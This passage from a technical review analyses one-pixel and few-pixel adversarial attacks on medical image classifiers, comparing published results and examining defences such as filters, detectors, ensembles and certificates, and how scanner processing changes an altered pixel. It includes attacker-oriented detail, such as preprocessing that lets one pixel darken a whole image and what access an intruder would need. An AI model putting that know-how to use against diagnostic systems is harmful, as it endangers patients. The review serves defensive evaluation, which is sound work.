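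On tissue images, the success rate fell so far at the larger size that the researchers considered it too low to analyze meaningfully which classes changed into which. On skin images, the rate for dermatofibroma rose, mainly because more images were misclassified as basal cell carcinoma. Tsai and Lin concluded that size and success have no absolute correlation. The tissue result deserves more weight because that collection has 100,000 images, while the dermatofibroma class has only 115.

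The larger images also had 49 times as many positions for the same search to cover. The drop on tissue could therefore mean that a single pixel matters less in a large image, that the search found fewer of the pixels that matter, or both.

The later paper improves on the earlier one by stating that the researchers kept only images that the network classified correctly, which makes it more likely that they also did so in 2023. It still has no random control, and its abstract repeats the claim that medical images have difficulty surviving a one-pixel attack, although most of the full-sized tissue images did survive. Morshed and colleagues summarise the paper with a single success rate of around 90%, which cannot be correct for both image sizes.

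### Tens of pixels

Wang and colleagues pruned whole-image noise to find how few pixels they needed to change, rather than fixing a budget. They attacked a pretrained ResNet-50 and only tried to change its classifications from disease to no disease.

| Images | Images given noise | Noise succeeded | Fewest pixels | Mean | Most pixels | Mean share of image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-ray, emphysema | 374 | 100% | 11 | 30 | 55 | 0.06% |
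| Skin lesion | 103 | 64% | 7 | 18 | 35 | 0.04% |
| Retina, diabetic retinopathy | 1,156 | 100% | 7 | 11 | 21 | 0.02% |

The averages may come from far fewer images than the noise test. Wang and colleagues do not state how many images they averaged, and their plots of the search follow 15 randomly selected samples. If the averages come from only five images of each kind, that is too few to show that X-rays need more pixels than skin images, given standard deviations of 13.9 pixels for X-rays and 11.2 for skin. The skin average also leaves out the 36% of images on which noise never worked. Those images are probably harder to attack, so the typical skin image may need more than 18 pixels.

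Wang and colleagues state no limit on how far each pixel may change, so the 0.02% to 0.06% describes the area affected and not how visible the change is. They also don't give the accuracy of their classifiers, so a reader cannot tell whether the networks' correct diagnoses were far from the decision threshold or close to it before the attack.

They also do not report whether the changed pixels covered signs of disease. For emphysema this hardly matters, because the damage usually spreads through much of the lung and 55 pixels would fill a patch of only about 7 × 8. It matters more for early diabetic retinopathy, which can show as a few tiny red dots. After the image has shrunk to 224 × 224, 11 well-placed pixels might remove some of them. This makes the retinopathy count, the lowest in the table, the hardest to interpret.

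The noise was much less effective on healthy images than on diseased ones, the opposite of what Tsai, Lin and Lee found in their greyscale experiments. One reason may be that noise across a whole image can hide signs of disease, which a single pixel cannot do. The networks may also have defaulted to different labels for unusual images. Wang and colleagues leave the cause to future work.

### What a larger pixel budget buys

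The two studies seem to disagree about whether a one-pixel attack can work on a 224 × 224 medical image. Wang and colleagues thought it impractical, but in the 2023 experiments, changing one pixel altered the classification of more than 60% of the normal X-rays and retinal scans. The results for diseased images are compatible. Tsai, Lin and Lee hid a disease in at most 2% of their multi-class greyscale attempts with up to three pixels, and Wang and colleagues always needed at least seven.

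The second study's results imply that the success rate rises steeply with the pixel budget. With its method, a budget of six pixels would have hidden disease in none of the images included in the averages, and a budget of 55 would have hidden it in all of them. The true rise may start earlier, because these counts are upper bounds on the number of pixels needed. The two sets of results do not form one curve, because they come from different networks and diseases and there are no measurements between three and seven pixels.

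Changing more pixels can also make the classifier more confident in its wrong answer. When Wang and colleagues had pruned the noise to about 100 pixels, or 0.2% of the image, the disease score was still very low, but it gradually rose back towards 0.5 as they removed more. An attacker who changes 100 pixels therefore gets a firm "no disease" instead of the marginal one that the minimum number gives. Going from one pixel to three gave no such benefit for false findings, whose average confidence on ResNet-50 went from 0.835 to 0.826.

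By area, an attack that changes tens of pixels in a diagnostic image is about the same size as Su and colleagues' one-pixel attack on photographs. One pixel is 0.098% of a CIFAR-10 image. The average of 30 pixels on an X-ray is a smaller share, and the maximum of 55 is 0.11%.

There appears to be no published experiment from 2025 or 2026 that varies the number of changed pixels on diagnostic images. Tsai, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Defense for Medical Images*, used one-pixel attacks on skin, tissue, retinal and chest images to produce test material for a denoising network. *Adversarial Attacks Expose Path-Dependent Failures in Discrete Medical Image Tokenizers* (2026) uses 128 images per class from the same pneumonia collection as the 2023 study, but limits how much each pixel can change rather than how many pixels change. Morshed and colleagues found virtually no standardised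 measurements of one-pixel attacks on vision transformers or on the image encoders of multimodal models, and warn against taking this as a sign that such models are safer or more fragile.

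## Filters, detectors and certificates against sparse changes

The classifiers in these experiments had no protection against altered pixels. A successful one-pixel attack often leaves a pixel whose value is far from those of its neighbors, so a hospital could try to remove such values before the classifier receives the image.

### Median filtering and small findings

A median filter moves a small window, often 3 × 3 pixels, across the image and replaces the centre pixel with the median of the nine values in the window. In this patch of grey tissue, an attacker has turned the centre pixel white:

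| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 100 | 102 | 98 |
| Middle | 101 | 255 | 103 |
| Bottom | 99 | 104 | 100 |

In ascending order, the values are 98, 99, 100, 100, 101, 102, 103, 104 and 255. The median is the fifth value, 101, so the filter replaces the white pixel with an ordinary tissue grey. A mean filter would put 118 there, and the white pixel would also brighten the eight pixels around it.

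A real finding of similar size disappears in the same way. Suppose a microcalcification, a speck of calcium that can be an early sign of breast cancer, covers 2 × 2 pixels at a grey level of 180. No 3 × 3 window can contain more than four of its pixels, so at least five of the nine values are tissue, the median is also tissue, and the filter erases the speck. A 3 × 3 speck loses its corners and becomes a cross of five pixels. A second pass reduces the cross to its centre, and a third removes the centre.

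An attacker can use the same arithmetic. Five white pixels arranged in a cross leave one white pixel after filtering, so the filter raises the number of pixels needed for a one-pixel attack to about five. Wang and colleagues changed more than five pixels in every image they attacked.

A gentler filter replaces a pixel only if it differs from the median by more than a set amount. With a limit of 100 grey levels, it would remove the white pixel above, which is 154 levels from the median, and keep the calcium, which is 79 levels away. It would probably stop many attacks like those on CIFAR-10, where the average change was well over 100 levels per channel. But an attacker who knows the limit can stay below it, for example by matching the pixel's colour to its surroundings.

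Developers can also train a network to do the cleaning. In the formulation that Dong and colleagues give, the cleaning module ψ minimises the average over the training images of

L(f(ψ(x + δ)), y) + λ L(f(ψ(x)), y)

where f is the diagnostic network, L is its loss and y is the correct label. The first term penalises wrong diagnoses on attacked images after cleaning, and the second does the same for unaltered images. The weight λ sets the balance between them. Because the loss is an average, it can be low even if the module erases the findings in the few images where they are tiny.

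Most published recovery rates come from photographs. Morshed and colleagues list a method that denoises selected patches and defended against 98.6% of one-pixel attacks on CIFAR-10, and an image recovery method that restored 98.7% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and handwritten digits. They warn that the denoiser can degrade clean images. Their comparison includes only one cleaning result for diagnostic images, in which an autoencoder recovered 16% accuracy on children's chest X-rays under PGD, a dense attack.

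A recovery rate also depends on which system the attacker queried. If testers attack the bare classifier and filter the images afterwards, the search cannot adapt to the filter. If they attack the filter and classifier together, every score includes the filter's effect, so differential evolution will favour pixels that survive it, even if the attacker does not know there is a filter.

### Detecting an attacked tile

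A detector sets a suspect image aside for a person to check instead of repairing it. In *Detecting One-Pixel Attacks Using Variational Autoencoders*, Alatalo, Sipola and Kokkonen (2022) built one for the tissue tiles that the JAMK group had attacked earlier. It uses a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a probability distribution and then rebuilds the image from a sample of that distribution. The network reduced the 12,288 colour values of each tile to 500 numbers.

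Alatalo and colleagues trained the autoencoder only on unaltered tiles, so it learned to rebuild ordinary tissue. When an attacked tile came in, the rebuilt version never contained the odd pixel. They measured the difference between a tile x and its rebuilt version x̂ with the Minkowski distance:

D = (Σᵢ |xᵢ − x̂ᵢ|ᵖ)^(1/p)

With p = 2, this is the ordinary Euclidean distance. They chose p = 7, which gives large errors much more weight. Suppose every value in the rebuilt tile is off by 0.02, on a scale from 0 to 1, and an attack raises one of those errors to 0.6. The Euclidean distance rises only from 2.22 to 2.30, which is easy to miss. With p = 7, the distance rises from 0.08 to 0.60.

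The detector flagged 7,993 of 8,484 attacked tiles (94%), including all 322 for which the attack had changed the classifier's label. Morshed and colleagues list this result as 100% detection, which is true only for those 322 successful attacks. Even with no misses in 322 cases, the true miss rate for such attacks could still be about 1%.

Alatalo and colleagues give no figure for false alarms. They chose the threshold to balance missed attacks against false alarms, and the detector wrongly flagged one of the two unaltered tiles they show as examples. The missing figure matters because attacks are presumably rare. If a detector caught every attack but wrongly flagged 5% of clean images, and one image in 10,000 had been attacked, staff would have to examine about 500 false alarms for each real attack.

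The attacker in this test did not know about the detector. The attacked tiles came from the 2020 experiment, where most of the changed pixels were bright yellow. Alatalo and colleagues argue that catching large colour changes is enough, because small ones often fail to change the label. But they did not test the detector on the colour-matched attack, which did hide some mitoses. An attacker who could query the detector could also add its anomaly score to the search objective, much as the colour-matched attack added a colour penalty.

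The method may also work less well on other kinds of image. When Alatalo and colleagues gave the autoencoder a picture of a cat, it rebuilt the eyes, nose and mouth well but got the colours badly wrong. They concluded that the detector relies on colour errors, since the tissue tiles are very uniform in colour. A greyscale X-ray has no unusual hue to detect, and a white dot on it may be calcium rather than an attacked pixel. *An approach to detecting l0 optimized attacks on image processing neural networks* criticises existing detectors for being tied to one dataset or model and proposes a statistical analysis of the input pixels instead.

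Attackers who adapt are a problem for medical defences in general. *The Security of Deep Learning Defences for Medical Imaging* (2022) describes successful attacks on five such defences. It recommends digital signatures, which DICOM, the standard format for medical images, already supports. A signature reveals any change made after signing, whether to one pixel or to thousands, but not changes made earlier. It also does not make the classifier less sensitive to such changes.

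### Training on attacked images and combining networks

Adversarial training is meant to reduce that sensitivity. For one-pixel attacks it takes a lot of computation, because the developer has to search for a damaging pixel in every training image during each round of training. At 10,100 queries per search, attacking 5,000 training images once would take about 50 million queries.

Developers more often train against dense changes, which need far fewer steps, but this protection may not carry over to sparse attacks. *Robustness Certificates for Sparse Adversarial Attacks by Randomized Ablation* (Levine and Feizi, 2019) compares networks on MNIST, a collection of 28 × 28 pixel images of handwritten digits. A sparse attack had to change a median of 9 pixels to fool an ordinary network, but only 4 to fool a network trained to resist L∞ changes. Both networks classified about 99% of unaltered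 digits correctly. A developer who adds adversarial training to a diagnostic network therefore has to test it separately against sparse attacks.

Paul and colleagues combined training on attacked images with an ensemble, a group of networks that classify an image together, each trained from different random starting weights. *Mitigating adversarial attacks on medical imaging understanding systems* (Paul, Goldgof and colleagues, 2023), a patent on the method, describes combining the networks' probability outputs into one and using it to label the image. If three networks give a nodule malignancy scores of 0.9, 0.85 and 0.8, and an altered pixel lowers the first to 0.2, the average is still 0.62. To lower the average below 0.5, the attacker usually needs a pixel that affects more than one network.

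After the one-pixel attack, the defended ensemble was 81.43% accurate, compared with 72.15% to 73% for the three undefended networks. It was also more accurate than any of the three were on unaltered images, where the best reached 76%. If the test set had 237 images, as the percentages suggest, the attacked ensemble classified 13 more correctly than the best single network did without an attack.

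This suggests that much of the gain came from a better classifier. Ensembles often improve accuracy even without an attack, and extra training images can too. Measuring the protection separately would require the ensemble's accuracy before the attack, which Paul and colleagues do not give in their abstract. If it was 82%, the attack did almost no damage, but if it was 85%, the attack lowered the ensemble's accuracy about as much as it had lowered that of the single networks. They also do not state there whether they repeated the search on the full ensemble or reused pixels found on one network. Reused pixels would make the defence look stronger than it is, because they were not chosen to fool the other networks.

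### Randomised ablation

Every result so far depends on which attacks the testers tried. A robustness certificate covers all attacks within a stated budget, even if the attacker knows everything about the defence. Levine and Feizi obtain one by hiding most of the image.

Levine and Feizi's method makes many copies of an image with d pixels. Each copy keeps m randomly chosen pixels and hides the rest. A network trained on such copies classifies each one, and the method returns the most common label. Hidden pixels need their own code because black is a real pixel value. For a greyscale image, Levine and Feizi store each pixel value s as the pair (s, 1 − s), so black is (0, 1) and white is (1, 0). A hidden pixel is (0, 0).

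Suppose an attacker alters r pixels. A copy that hides all of them looks exactly as it did before the attack, so its vote cannot change. Only copies that show at least one altered pixel can vote differently, and the share of those copies is

Δ = 1 − C(d − r, m) / C(d, m)

where C(d, m) is the number of ways to choose m pixels from d. This is the most by which any label's share of the votes can change. If the winning label has a share of p, and p − Δ is more than 0.5, it keeps its majority whatever the attacker does to those r pixels.

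A 224 × 224 image has d = 50,176 pixels. If each copy keeps 500 of them, a given pixel appears in about 1% of the copies, so altering one pixel can shift the vote share by at most 0.01. For 30 altered pixels, the average that Wang and colleagues needed on chest X-rays, the maximum shift Δ is 0.26, so the winning label needs more than 0.76 of the votes to be certified. For 55 pixels, the most they needed, it needs more than 0.92.

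The program cannot classify every possible copy, so it estimates the vote share from a sample. Levine and Feizi used 10,000 copies per image, and each certificate holds with 95% confidence. They tested 400 ImageNet photographs with a ResNet-50. Without the protection, that network is 76.15% accurate. The last column below shows the highest certificate the formula allows, which requires nearly all the votes to agree.

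| Pixels kept per copy | Accuracy | Median certificate, all images | Median certificate, correct images | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 52.75% | 0 pixels | 63 pixels | 69 pixels |
| 1,000 | 61.00% | 16 pixels | 33 pixels | 34 pixels |
| 2,000 | 62.50% | 11 pixels | 16 pixels | 17 pixels |

With 500 pixels, the median certificate over all images is low because the classifier got nearly half of the images wrong, and a misclassified image gets no certificate. At least half of the correctly classified photographs had a certificate of 63 pixels or more, which requires about 97% of the copies to receive the same label.

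The voting system lowers accuracy by 14 to 23 percentage points and requires thousands of network runs for each image. The certificate applies only to this system, so a hospital that kept its existing classifier would not benefit from it.

A certificate gives a lower limit on the number of pixels an attacker needs to change, while any successful attack gives an upper one. On MNIST, where each copy kept 45 of 784 pixels, the median certificate was 8 pixels, meaning an attacker would need at least 9. Levine and Feizi also attacked the complete voting system and needed a median of 31 pixels, compared with 9 for an ordinary network. The true minimum for the voting system on a typical digit therefore lies between 9 and 31. Accuracy on unaltered digits was 96.7%, having fallen much less than on photographs.

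Later methods remove the randomness. *Provable Adversarial Robustness for Fractional Lp Threat Models* (2022) includes a deterministic version of ablation. In its simplest form, such a method divides the pixels into separate groups and takes one vote from each, so an altered pixel can change only one vote. With 100 groups and a result of 80 to 20, the winner is safe against any 29 altered pixels, because the vote could fall no further than 51 to 49. These certificates can be stated in either whole pixels or single colour channels, so a reader comparing them has to check the unit.

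*Certified Robustness against Sparse Adversarial Perturbations via Data Localization* (2024) introduces another deterministic method, Box-NN. On handwritten digits and clothing images, it gave better certificates than randomised ablation for most numbers of altered pixels, but it too traded accuracy against robustness.

### Verifying an existing network

Few-pixel verification tries to prove that a given network, with no voting added, will assign an image the same label however an attacker changes any t pixels. This is difficult because there are so many possible sets of pixels. A 224 × 224 image has about 1.26 billion pairs of pixels and more than 10¹⁷ sets of four.

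*Boosting Few-Pixel Robustness Verification via Covering Verification Designs* (2024) describes how to check many sets of pixels at once. The verifier chooses blocks of more than t pixels so that every set of t pixels lies inside at least one block. For each block, it tries to prove that the label stays the same whatever values the block's pixels take. This is an L∞ problem, for which many verification programs already exist. If the proof succeeds for every block, no change to t pixels can alter the label.

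For example, seven pixels form 21 pairs. The seven blocks 123, 145, 167, 246, 257, 347 and 356 contain all of them, so seven proofs can replace 21. Larger blocks reduce the number of proofs but make each one harder, because more pixels can vary together. The verifier may fail on a block because of a change to more than t pixels, which exceeds the budget, so a failed proof does not mean that an attack exists. The paper's verifier, CoVerD, predicts the block sizes of several possible arrangements and picks one without building them all, which saves time and memory. *FocusBranch* (2026) uses branch-and-bound, which keeps splitting a problem into smaller cases and discards those it can settle.

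There appears to be no published pixel-count certificate for a diagnostic classifier. Levine and Feizi tested only digits and photographs, and the comparison with Box-NN used digits and clothing. An exhaustive search would already show whether changing any one greyscale pixel could alter the classification of a full-sized medical image.

### The pixel count behind a certificate

A verifier can't run until someone sets t, the number of pixels an attacker may change. Randomised ablation gives the largest t it can certify for each image, but the developer still has to choose how many pixels to keep in each ablated copy. A hospital also has to decide whether a certificate of, say, 16 pixels is enough, and no one has yet justified a threshold on clinical grounds.

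Setting a certificate's pixel count very high is not a safe choice, because the certificate then also covers changes that remove or add signs of disease. If a mammogram's only abnormality is a four-pixel speck of calcium, a four-pixel certificate guarantees that the classifier will still report disease after someone overwrites the speck. A healthy image with the same certificate would have to keep its "normal" label if such a speck appeared.

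In randomised ablation, this conflict also reduces sensitivity. The formula for the effect of r altered pixels also gives the share of copies that show any part of an r-pixel finding. With 500 pixels kept, only 4% of the copies would show at least one pixel of the calcium speck. The other 96% would look the same as copies of the healthy breast, so the speck could hardly ever decide the vote. To appear in more than half of the copies, a finding must cover at least 70 pixels, one more than the highest certificate of 69.

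Keeping more pixels per copy would make smaller findings visible, but it would correspondingly lower the highest possible certificate. Hiding pixels should impair the detection of a widespread disease such as emphysema less than the detection of a microcalcification or early diabetic retinopathy. The ImageNet results cannot show how large this difference would be, because the object in a photograph usually covers far more than a few pixels.

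## What one pixel amounts to between the scanner and the classifier

Attack budgets and certificates count pixels in the image that reaches the network, usually 224 × 224. A scanner records many more, and software corrects, stores, rescales and shrinks the image before the classifier receives it. These steps can weaken or erase a change to one pixel, spread it to neighbouring pixels, or cause it to alter the whole image. Pixel count is also only one measure of a change, and other measures can rank two changes in the opposite order.

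### Two changes, measured four ways

In a 224 × 224 greyscale image with values from 0 to 1, one attacker might turn a single black pixel white, while another might brighten every pixel by 2/255, or two grey levels.

| Measure | One pixel, black to white | Every pixel, 2/255 brighter |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | 1 | 50,176 |
| L2 | 1 | 1.76 |
| L∞ | 1 | 0.008 |
| Peak signal-to-noise ratio | 47 dB | 42 dB |

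The white pixel is a smaller change than the overall brightening when measured by L0 or L2, but more than 100 times as large when measured by L∞.

The peak signal-to-noise ratio compares the mean squared change (MSE) with the largest value a pixel can have, which is 1 here:

PSNR = 10 log₁₀(1 / MSE) = 10 log₁₀(n / ‖δ‖₂²)

where n is the number of pixels. A higher ratio means that the altered image is closer to the original. Morshed and colleagues list it among the measures that a good evaluation of a one-pixel attack generally reports. Here it favours the white pixel by 5 dB, although a reader may well notice a white dot and is unlikely to notice that the whole image is two levels brighter.

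In the formula, the ratio depends only on L2 and the size of the image. The same white pixel gives a ratio of 30 dB in a 32 × 32 photograph, 36 dB in a 64 × 64 tissue tile and 67 dB in a 2,240 × 2,240 X-ray. Researchers who attack larger images will therefore report better ratios for the same change.

Limiting the sum of all the changes, the L1 norm, leaves a similar ambiguity. One white pixel on black has an L1 norm of 1, and so does a change of 0.01 to each of 100 pixels. Shirian and colleagues distinguish the two by their "effective support", ‖δ‖₁² / ‖δ‖₂², which is 1 for the white pixel and 100 for the faint changes. In all 18 of their main tests on classifiers of ordinary photographs, they could cap each change at 32/255 or less and keep at least 95% of the attack's success, so those attacks did not need the conspicuous pixels that the L1 budget allowed.

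The norms and the signal-to-noise ratio also do not depend on how the changed pixels are arranged. Gauntt, Ranger and colleagues (2024), in *Acceptance Testing and Quality Control of Digital Radiographic Imaging Systems*, a guide for hospital physicists, explain that people are extremely sensitive to lines. A detector fault that makes one row slightly too bright can produce an obvious line even though each of its pixels would pass a test for defects. Scattering the same changes across the image would not change any of the four measures in the table.

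### From the detector to a greyscale image

Gauntt and colleagues distinguish three versions of an X-ray image. The detector produces raw data. Software corrects these data for defective detector elements, uneven brightness and differences in sensitivity to produce the version the DICOM standard calls "for processing". Filters and non-linear conversions then turn this into the "for presentation" version that doctors read.

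Each step can change the size of an alteration. *X-ray imaging detector for radiological applications in the harsh environments* (2020) gives a common correction for uneven brightness:

I = k(Iᵣ − I_d) / (I_f − I_d)

Iᵣ is the raw value, I_d is the value recorded without X-rays, I_f is the value recorded with nothing in the beam, and k is usually the average of I_f − I_d over the image. If a pixel responds half as strongly as the average, the formula doubles any change to its raw value. Some systems also record the logarithm of the exposure, so raising the exposure from 1 to 2 units changes the pixel's value by more than six times as much as raising it from 9 to 10.

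Scanners commonly store 12 to 16 bits per pixel, or 4,096 to 65,536 grey levels, but many classifiers were developed for images with 256. If software maps a 12-bit image evenly onto 256 levels, every 16 stored levels become one, and a change of fewer than 16 stored levels may disappear.

More often, the software applies an intensity window. It spreads a chosen range of stored values over the 256 grey levels and turns everything below the range black and everything above it white. CT scans use Hounsfield units, on which air is about −1,000 and water is 0. A window for soft tissue might run from −160 to 240, and one for the lungs from −1,350 to 150. If an attacker adds 100 units to a voxel, the three-dimensional equivalent of a pixel, and its value stays inside the window, it brightens by 64 grey levels in the soft-tissue window and by 17 in the lung window. Raising a voxel from 300 to 3,000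 has no effect in either, because 300 is already white in both.

Some software instead stretches each image between its own darkest and brightest values, which allows one pixel to alter all the others. Suppose the tissue in a 16-bit image has values up to 4,000, and someone sets a single pixel to 65,535. After stretching, the tissue occupies only about the 16 darkest grey levels, and the picture is almost black. The change has an L0 size of 1 in the source image and perhaps close to 50,176 in the model input. Almost any position would work, so the attacker would not need to search for a vulnerable one. Developers can prevent this by using a fixed window or ignoring the most extreme values.

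Compression may also spread the change, unless the format is lossless and returns every pixel exactly. JPEG, in its usual lossy form, divides the image into 8 × 8 pixel blocks, describes each block as a sum of 64 wave patterns and rounds the strength of each pattern. A white pixel on black contributes to all or nearly all of the patterns, typically with a strength of 255/8, or about 32. Heavy compression can round contributions of this size to zero, particularly in the finest patterns. The pixel then comes back dimmer, with faint ripples around it, so that as many as 64 pixels have changed instead of one.

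### Resizing

Reducing the image usually weakens a single-pixel change the most. If software averages an X-ray of 2,240 × 2,240 pixels down to 224 × 224, each input pixel is the mean of a block of 10 × 10 source pixels. Changing one source pixel from black to white moves that mean by

255 / 100 = 2.55 grey levels

The attacks on CIFAR-10 changed pixels by well over 100 levels on average. To turn one input pixel from black to white, an attacker would have to change all 100 source pixels in its block. If the X-rays that Wang and colleagues attacked had been large enough to have 100 source pixels for each input pixel, their average of 30 changed input pixels could have meant changing 3,000 pixels in the source image.

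The calculation depends on the size of the original image. *Adversarial Attacks on Medical Image Classification* used chest X-rays of 1,024 × 1,024 pixels and skin photographs of 600 × 450. The largest image in the table is a mammogram described in *Elimination of Defects in Mammograms*. The last column assumes that software averages each image down to 224 × 224.

| Source image | Source pixels per input pixel | Largest effect of one source pixel |
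|---|---|---|
| Skin photograph, 600 × 450 | 5.4 | 47 levels |
| Chest X-ray, 1,024 × 1,024 | 21 | 12 levels |
| X-ray, 2,240 × 2,240 | 100 | 2.55 levels |
| Mammogram, 4,052 × 5,539 | 447 | 0.6 levels |

On the mammogram, rounding to whole grey levels may remove the change. A dense change survives resizing much better. If an attacker brightens every source pixel by 2/255, every average also rises by 2/255. Resizing therefore protects a classifier against isolated changes but not against changes shared by all the pixels in a block.

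Some software uses methods other than averaging. The simplest, subsampling, keeps one source pixel from each block and discards the other 99, so changing those has no effect. Changing the kept pixel moves the input pixel by the full 255 levels. Another method, bilinear interpolation without prior smoothing, uses only the four source pixels nearest the centre of the block.

| Method | Pixels used per block of 100 | Effect of changing one of them | Average over all 100 positions |
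|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging | 100 | 2.55 levels | 2.55 levels |
| Bilinear, no smoothing | 4 | 64 levels | 2.55 levels |
| Subsampling | 1 | 255 levels | 2.55 levels |

Changing a randomly chosen source pixel has the same average effect under all three methods, although the largest effect differs by a factor of 100. Subsampling therefore helps an attacker who knows which pixels the software keeps, but it has a 99% chance of removing a random fault. A study that alters source images has to report the resizing method as well as the number of changed pixels.

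After resizing, software usually normalises the image by subtracting an average value and dividing by a standard deviation. Networks pretrained on ImageNet often use a standard deviation of 0.229 for the red channel, so a change of 1 becomes 4.4. The number of changed pixels stays the same, but the L2 and L∞ norms of the change grow. A limit of 0.02 permits a change of about five grey levels if it applies before normalisation, and about one if it applies afterwards.

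### Slide tiles and CT volumes

Microscope slides often lack this protection. A digitised slide of 100,000 × 80,000 pixels contains 8 billion pixels, too many for a network to process at once, so software cuts it into tiles. If it cuts them at full resolution, a changed pixel reaches the classifier at full strength. That pixel is one in 8 billion on the slide but one in 4,096 in a 64 × 64 tile. If the software first reduces the slide to a quarter of its width and height, each tile pixel averages 16 slide pixels, and the effect falls to 16 grey levels.

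Korpihalkola and colleagues altered finished tiles in PNG, a lossless format, so the yellow pixels in their experiment reached IBM's detector unchanged. The same edit to a slide stored as a JPEG would have gone through compression first. JPEG compression often averages colour over neighbouring pixels, which would weaken an odd hue more than an odd brightness.

For CT, the unit of the budget is unclear. A chest scan with 300 slices of 512 × 512 contains about 79 million voxels. A budget of one pixel per slice lets an attacker change 300 of them, while a budget of one voxel per scan limits the change to a single slice. A network that takes slices at full size receives the change at full strength. If a network instead takes the whole scan reduced to 128 × 128 × 128, each input voxel averages about 37 originals, and a full-range change to one original shrinks to about 7 grey levels. Cropping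 a small region around a lung nodule at full resolution avoids this averaging.

### Who could change the pixel

*Adversarial Attacks on Medical Image Classification* searched for vulnerable positions in images that were already 224 × 224 pixels. To reproduce its results in a hospital, an attacker would have to control the software between the resizing step and the network. That attacker might also be able to overwrite the diagnosis, which would be far easier than searching for a pixel. The one-pixel attack makes more sense if the attacker can alter the input but not the output, or wants the hospital's records to show a genuine result from the classifier.

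An intruder in the image archive would change the source image, and the change would have to survive windowing and resizing. Doctors might also open the altered file. A physician interviewed for the same paper said that a doctor checks several images taken from different angles, along with the patient's records, so altering one image might achieve little. But the intruder would not be limited to one pixel. They could paint a white square of 10 × 10 pixels to produce one white pixel in the model input, or paint over a tumour entirely.

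The intruder would also need repeated access to the classifier, a copy of it, or a substitute network similar enough for the attack to transfer. Differential evolution takes thousands of queries to find an attack, but a hospital may run its classifier only once on each image. A dishonest doctor who submits images to an insurer has the same problem, and may not know how the insurer's software will resize them. Digital signatures could expose the intruder's edit, but not one made in memory after the software has checked the image's signature.

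### Accidental faults in detectors

Tsai, Lin and Lee suggested that faulty instruments and processing mistakes could accidentally cause a one-pixel error, and Korpihalkola and colleagues also mention errors in copying and transmitting data. In an uncompressed 12-bit image, one flipped bit could change a pixel by up to 2,048 levels, half the range. But PNG files contain checksums that expose most such errors, and because the format compresses the data, a flipped bit would usually garble many pixels.

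Defective detector elements are a more plausible cause. *John's Equation-based Consistency Condition and Corrupted Projection Restoration*, a paper on cone-beam CT, calls it normal for a detector with hundreds of thousands of cells to contain some. However, manufacturers expect these defects, and Gauntt and colleagues describe how the system corrects for them. During calibration, the system maps elements that respond too much, too little or not at all. In every later image, it fills in their pixels by interpolating from the neighbours. A known dead element therefore leaves a small patch of estimated tissue rather than a black or white dot.

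Elements can also fail between calibrations. The detector in *X-ray imaging detector for radiological applications in the harsh environments* develops stuck pixels as its sensor degrades, and stray X-rays that hit the sensor directly create more bright pixels. Its software finds both by comparing the image with a median-filtered copy, then replaces each with a weighted average of its neighbours. The patent *Method and apparatus for digital image defect correction and noise filtering* describes an older approach that ran a median filter over the whole image to catch random defects missing from the defect map. For an experimental CT scanner, *A cone-beam photon-counting CT dataset for spectral image reconstruction and deep learning* combines a stored table of bad pixels with a check of every scan that flags any pixel that counted fewer than 5 photons or more than 4,090.

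These corrections can remove real signals along with defects. *Absorption and Phase-Contrast Microtomography Using Direct X-Ray Detection* (2026), which describes using ordinary camera sensors to detect X-rays directly, warns that users must switch off the defect correction built into most cameras because it erases genuine events that affect only one pixel.

In mammography, software that corrects defective pixels has to avoid erasing microcalcifications. *A CMOS Image Readout Circuit with On-Chip Defective Pixel Detection and Correction* notes that people can confuse the two, and describes a detection rule by Chan. The rule sets aside the second-highest and second-lowest values among a pixel's eight neighbours. The average of the other six is *a*, and the difference between the two set aside is *r*. The rule flags the pixel as defective if its value lies outside the range from *a* − *r* to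 *a* + *r*.

This rule preserves the 2 × 2 calcium speck, at grey level 180 in tissue at 100, that a median filter would erase. Each speck pixel has three neighbours at 180 and five at 100, so r is 80, a is about 127, and the accepted range runs from 47 to 207. If the speck covered only one pixel, all eight neighbours would be at 100 and the rule would treat the calcium as a fault. It would also treat isolated white pixels from an attacker or a broken element as faults, provided they were already present when the correction ran.

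### Faults that get through

Some faults escape correction, and hospitals have limited means of checking for them. Gauntt and colleagues know of no reliable method for detecting bad pixels independent of the manufacturer's own tests, and call the problem a high priority for research. *Dead detector element detection in flat panels using convolutional neural networks* (2022) proposes a neural network to detect them. The *ACPSEM position paper*, which recommends quality checks for general X-ray equipment, suggests looking for defective elements when a hospital accepts a new system and every two years afterward. Its criterion is the absence of clinically significant clusters, so a system with isolated defects can pass.

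Setting the limit raises the same difficulty as setting an attack budget. *The effect of defect cluster size and interpolation on radiographic image quality* (2011) reports that there was then no quality standard for the number or size of defects allowed in a medical detector. It proposes, as a minimum, that defects must not reduce the diagnostic quality of the image. A stricter criterion would require any change they cause to be invisible to a person. These two criteria closely match Gilmer and colleagues' distinction between content-preserving and indistinguishable changes.

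The documented faults that reached patients' images were much larger than one pixel. The damaged mammograms in *Elimination of Defects in Mammograms* came from patient records and had bright vertical bands, tens to hundreds of pixels in size, some of which had erased all the information beneath them. A band 100 pixels wide running the full height of the 4,052 × 5,539 image would cover more than 1,200 pixels of a 224 × 224 model input. *Medical physics 3.0 versus 1.0* traces a radiologist's 2015 complaint about prominent grid lines on a chest X-ray, which staff suspected came from faulty detector calibration. These faults were found because people could see them, so the cases don't rule out isolated faults that nobody noticed.

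In CT, a single faulty detector element normally affects many voxels rather than one, because the scanner rotates around the patient and calculates the image from many projections, and the fault sits at the same place on the detector in all of them. *A Ring Artifact Correction Method* explains that uneven detector response leaves stripes in the combined projection data and rings in the finished image. Filling in the missing values does not always help, because linear interpolation typically causes streaks, according to the cone-beam CT paper. Testing a CT classifier against detector faults would therefore require adding rings and streaks to the images.

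### Random faults and optimised pixels

Even if a single wrong value reaches the model input, it is unlikely to land on a pixel that affects the diagnosis. Suppose every patient's 224 × 224 image had five pixels that would each change the diagnosis if turned white. A thorough attack would succeed on every image, while a random white pixel would change the diagnosis in about one image in 10,000.

A stuck detector element affects the same position in every image from that scanner, so the error it introduces is not entirely random. If the network is sensitive to that position in many patients, the classifier will keep making the same mistake until someone repairs the element or maps it out. Testers should therefore measure the error rate at each position across many patients and report the worst positions as well as the average.

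A realistic test would introduce the fault into the raw data, then apply the same correction, windowing, compression and resizing that the hospital uses. For projection X-rays, interpolation and averaging would probably remove most isolated faults. Software that stretches each image between its darkest and brightest values could be an exception, because one uncorrected bright element anywhere in the image would darken the rest.

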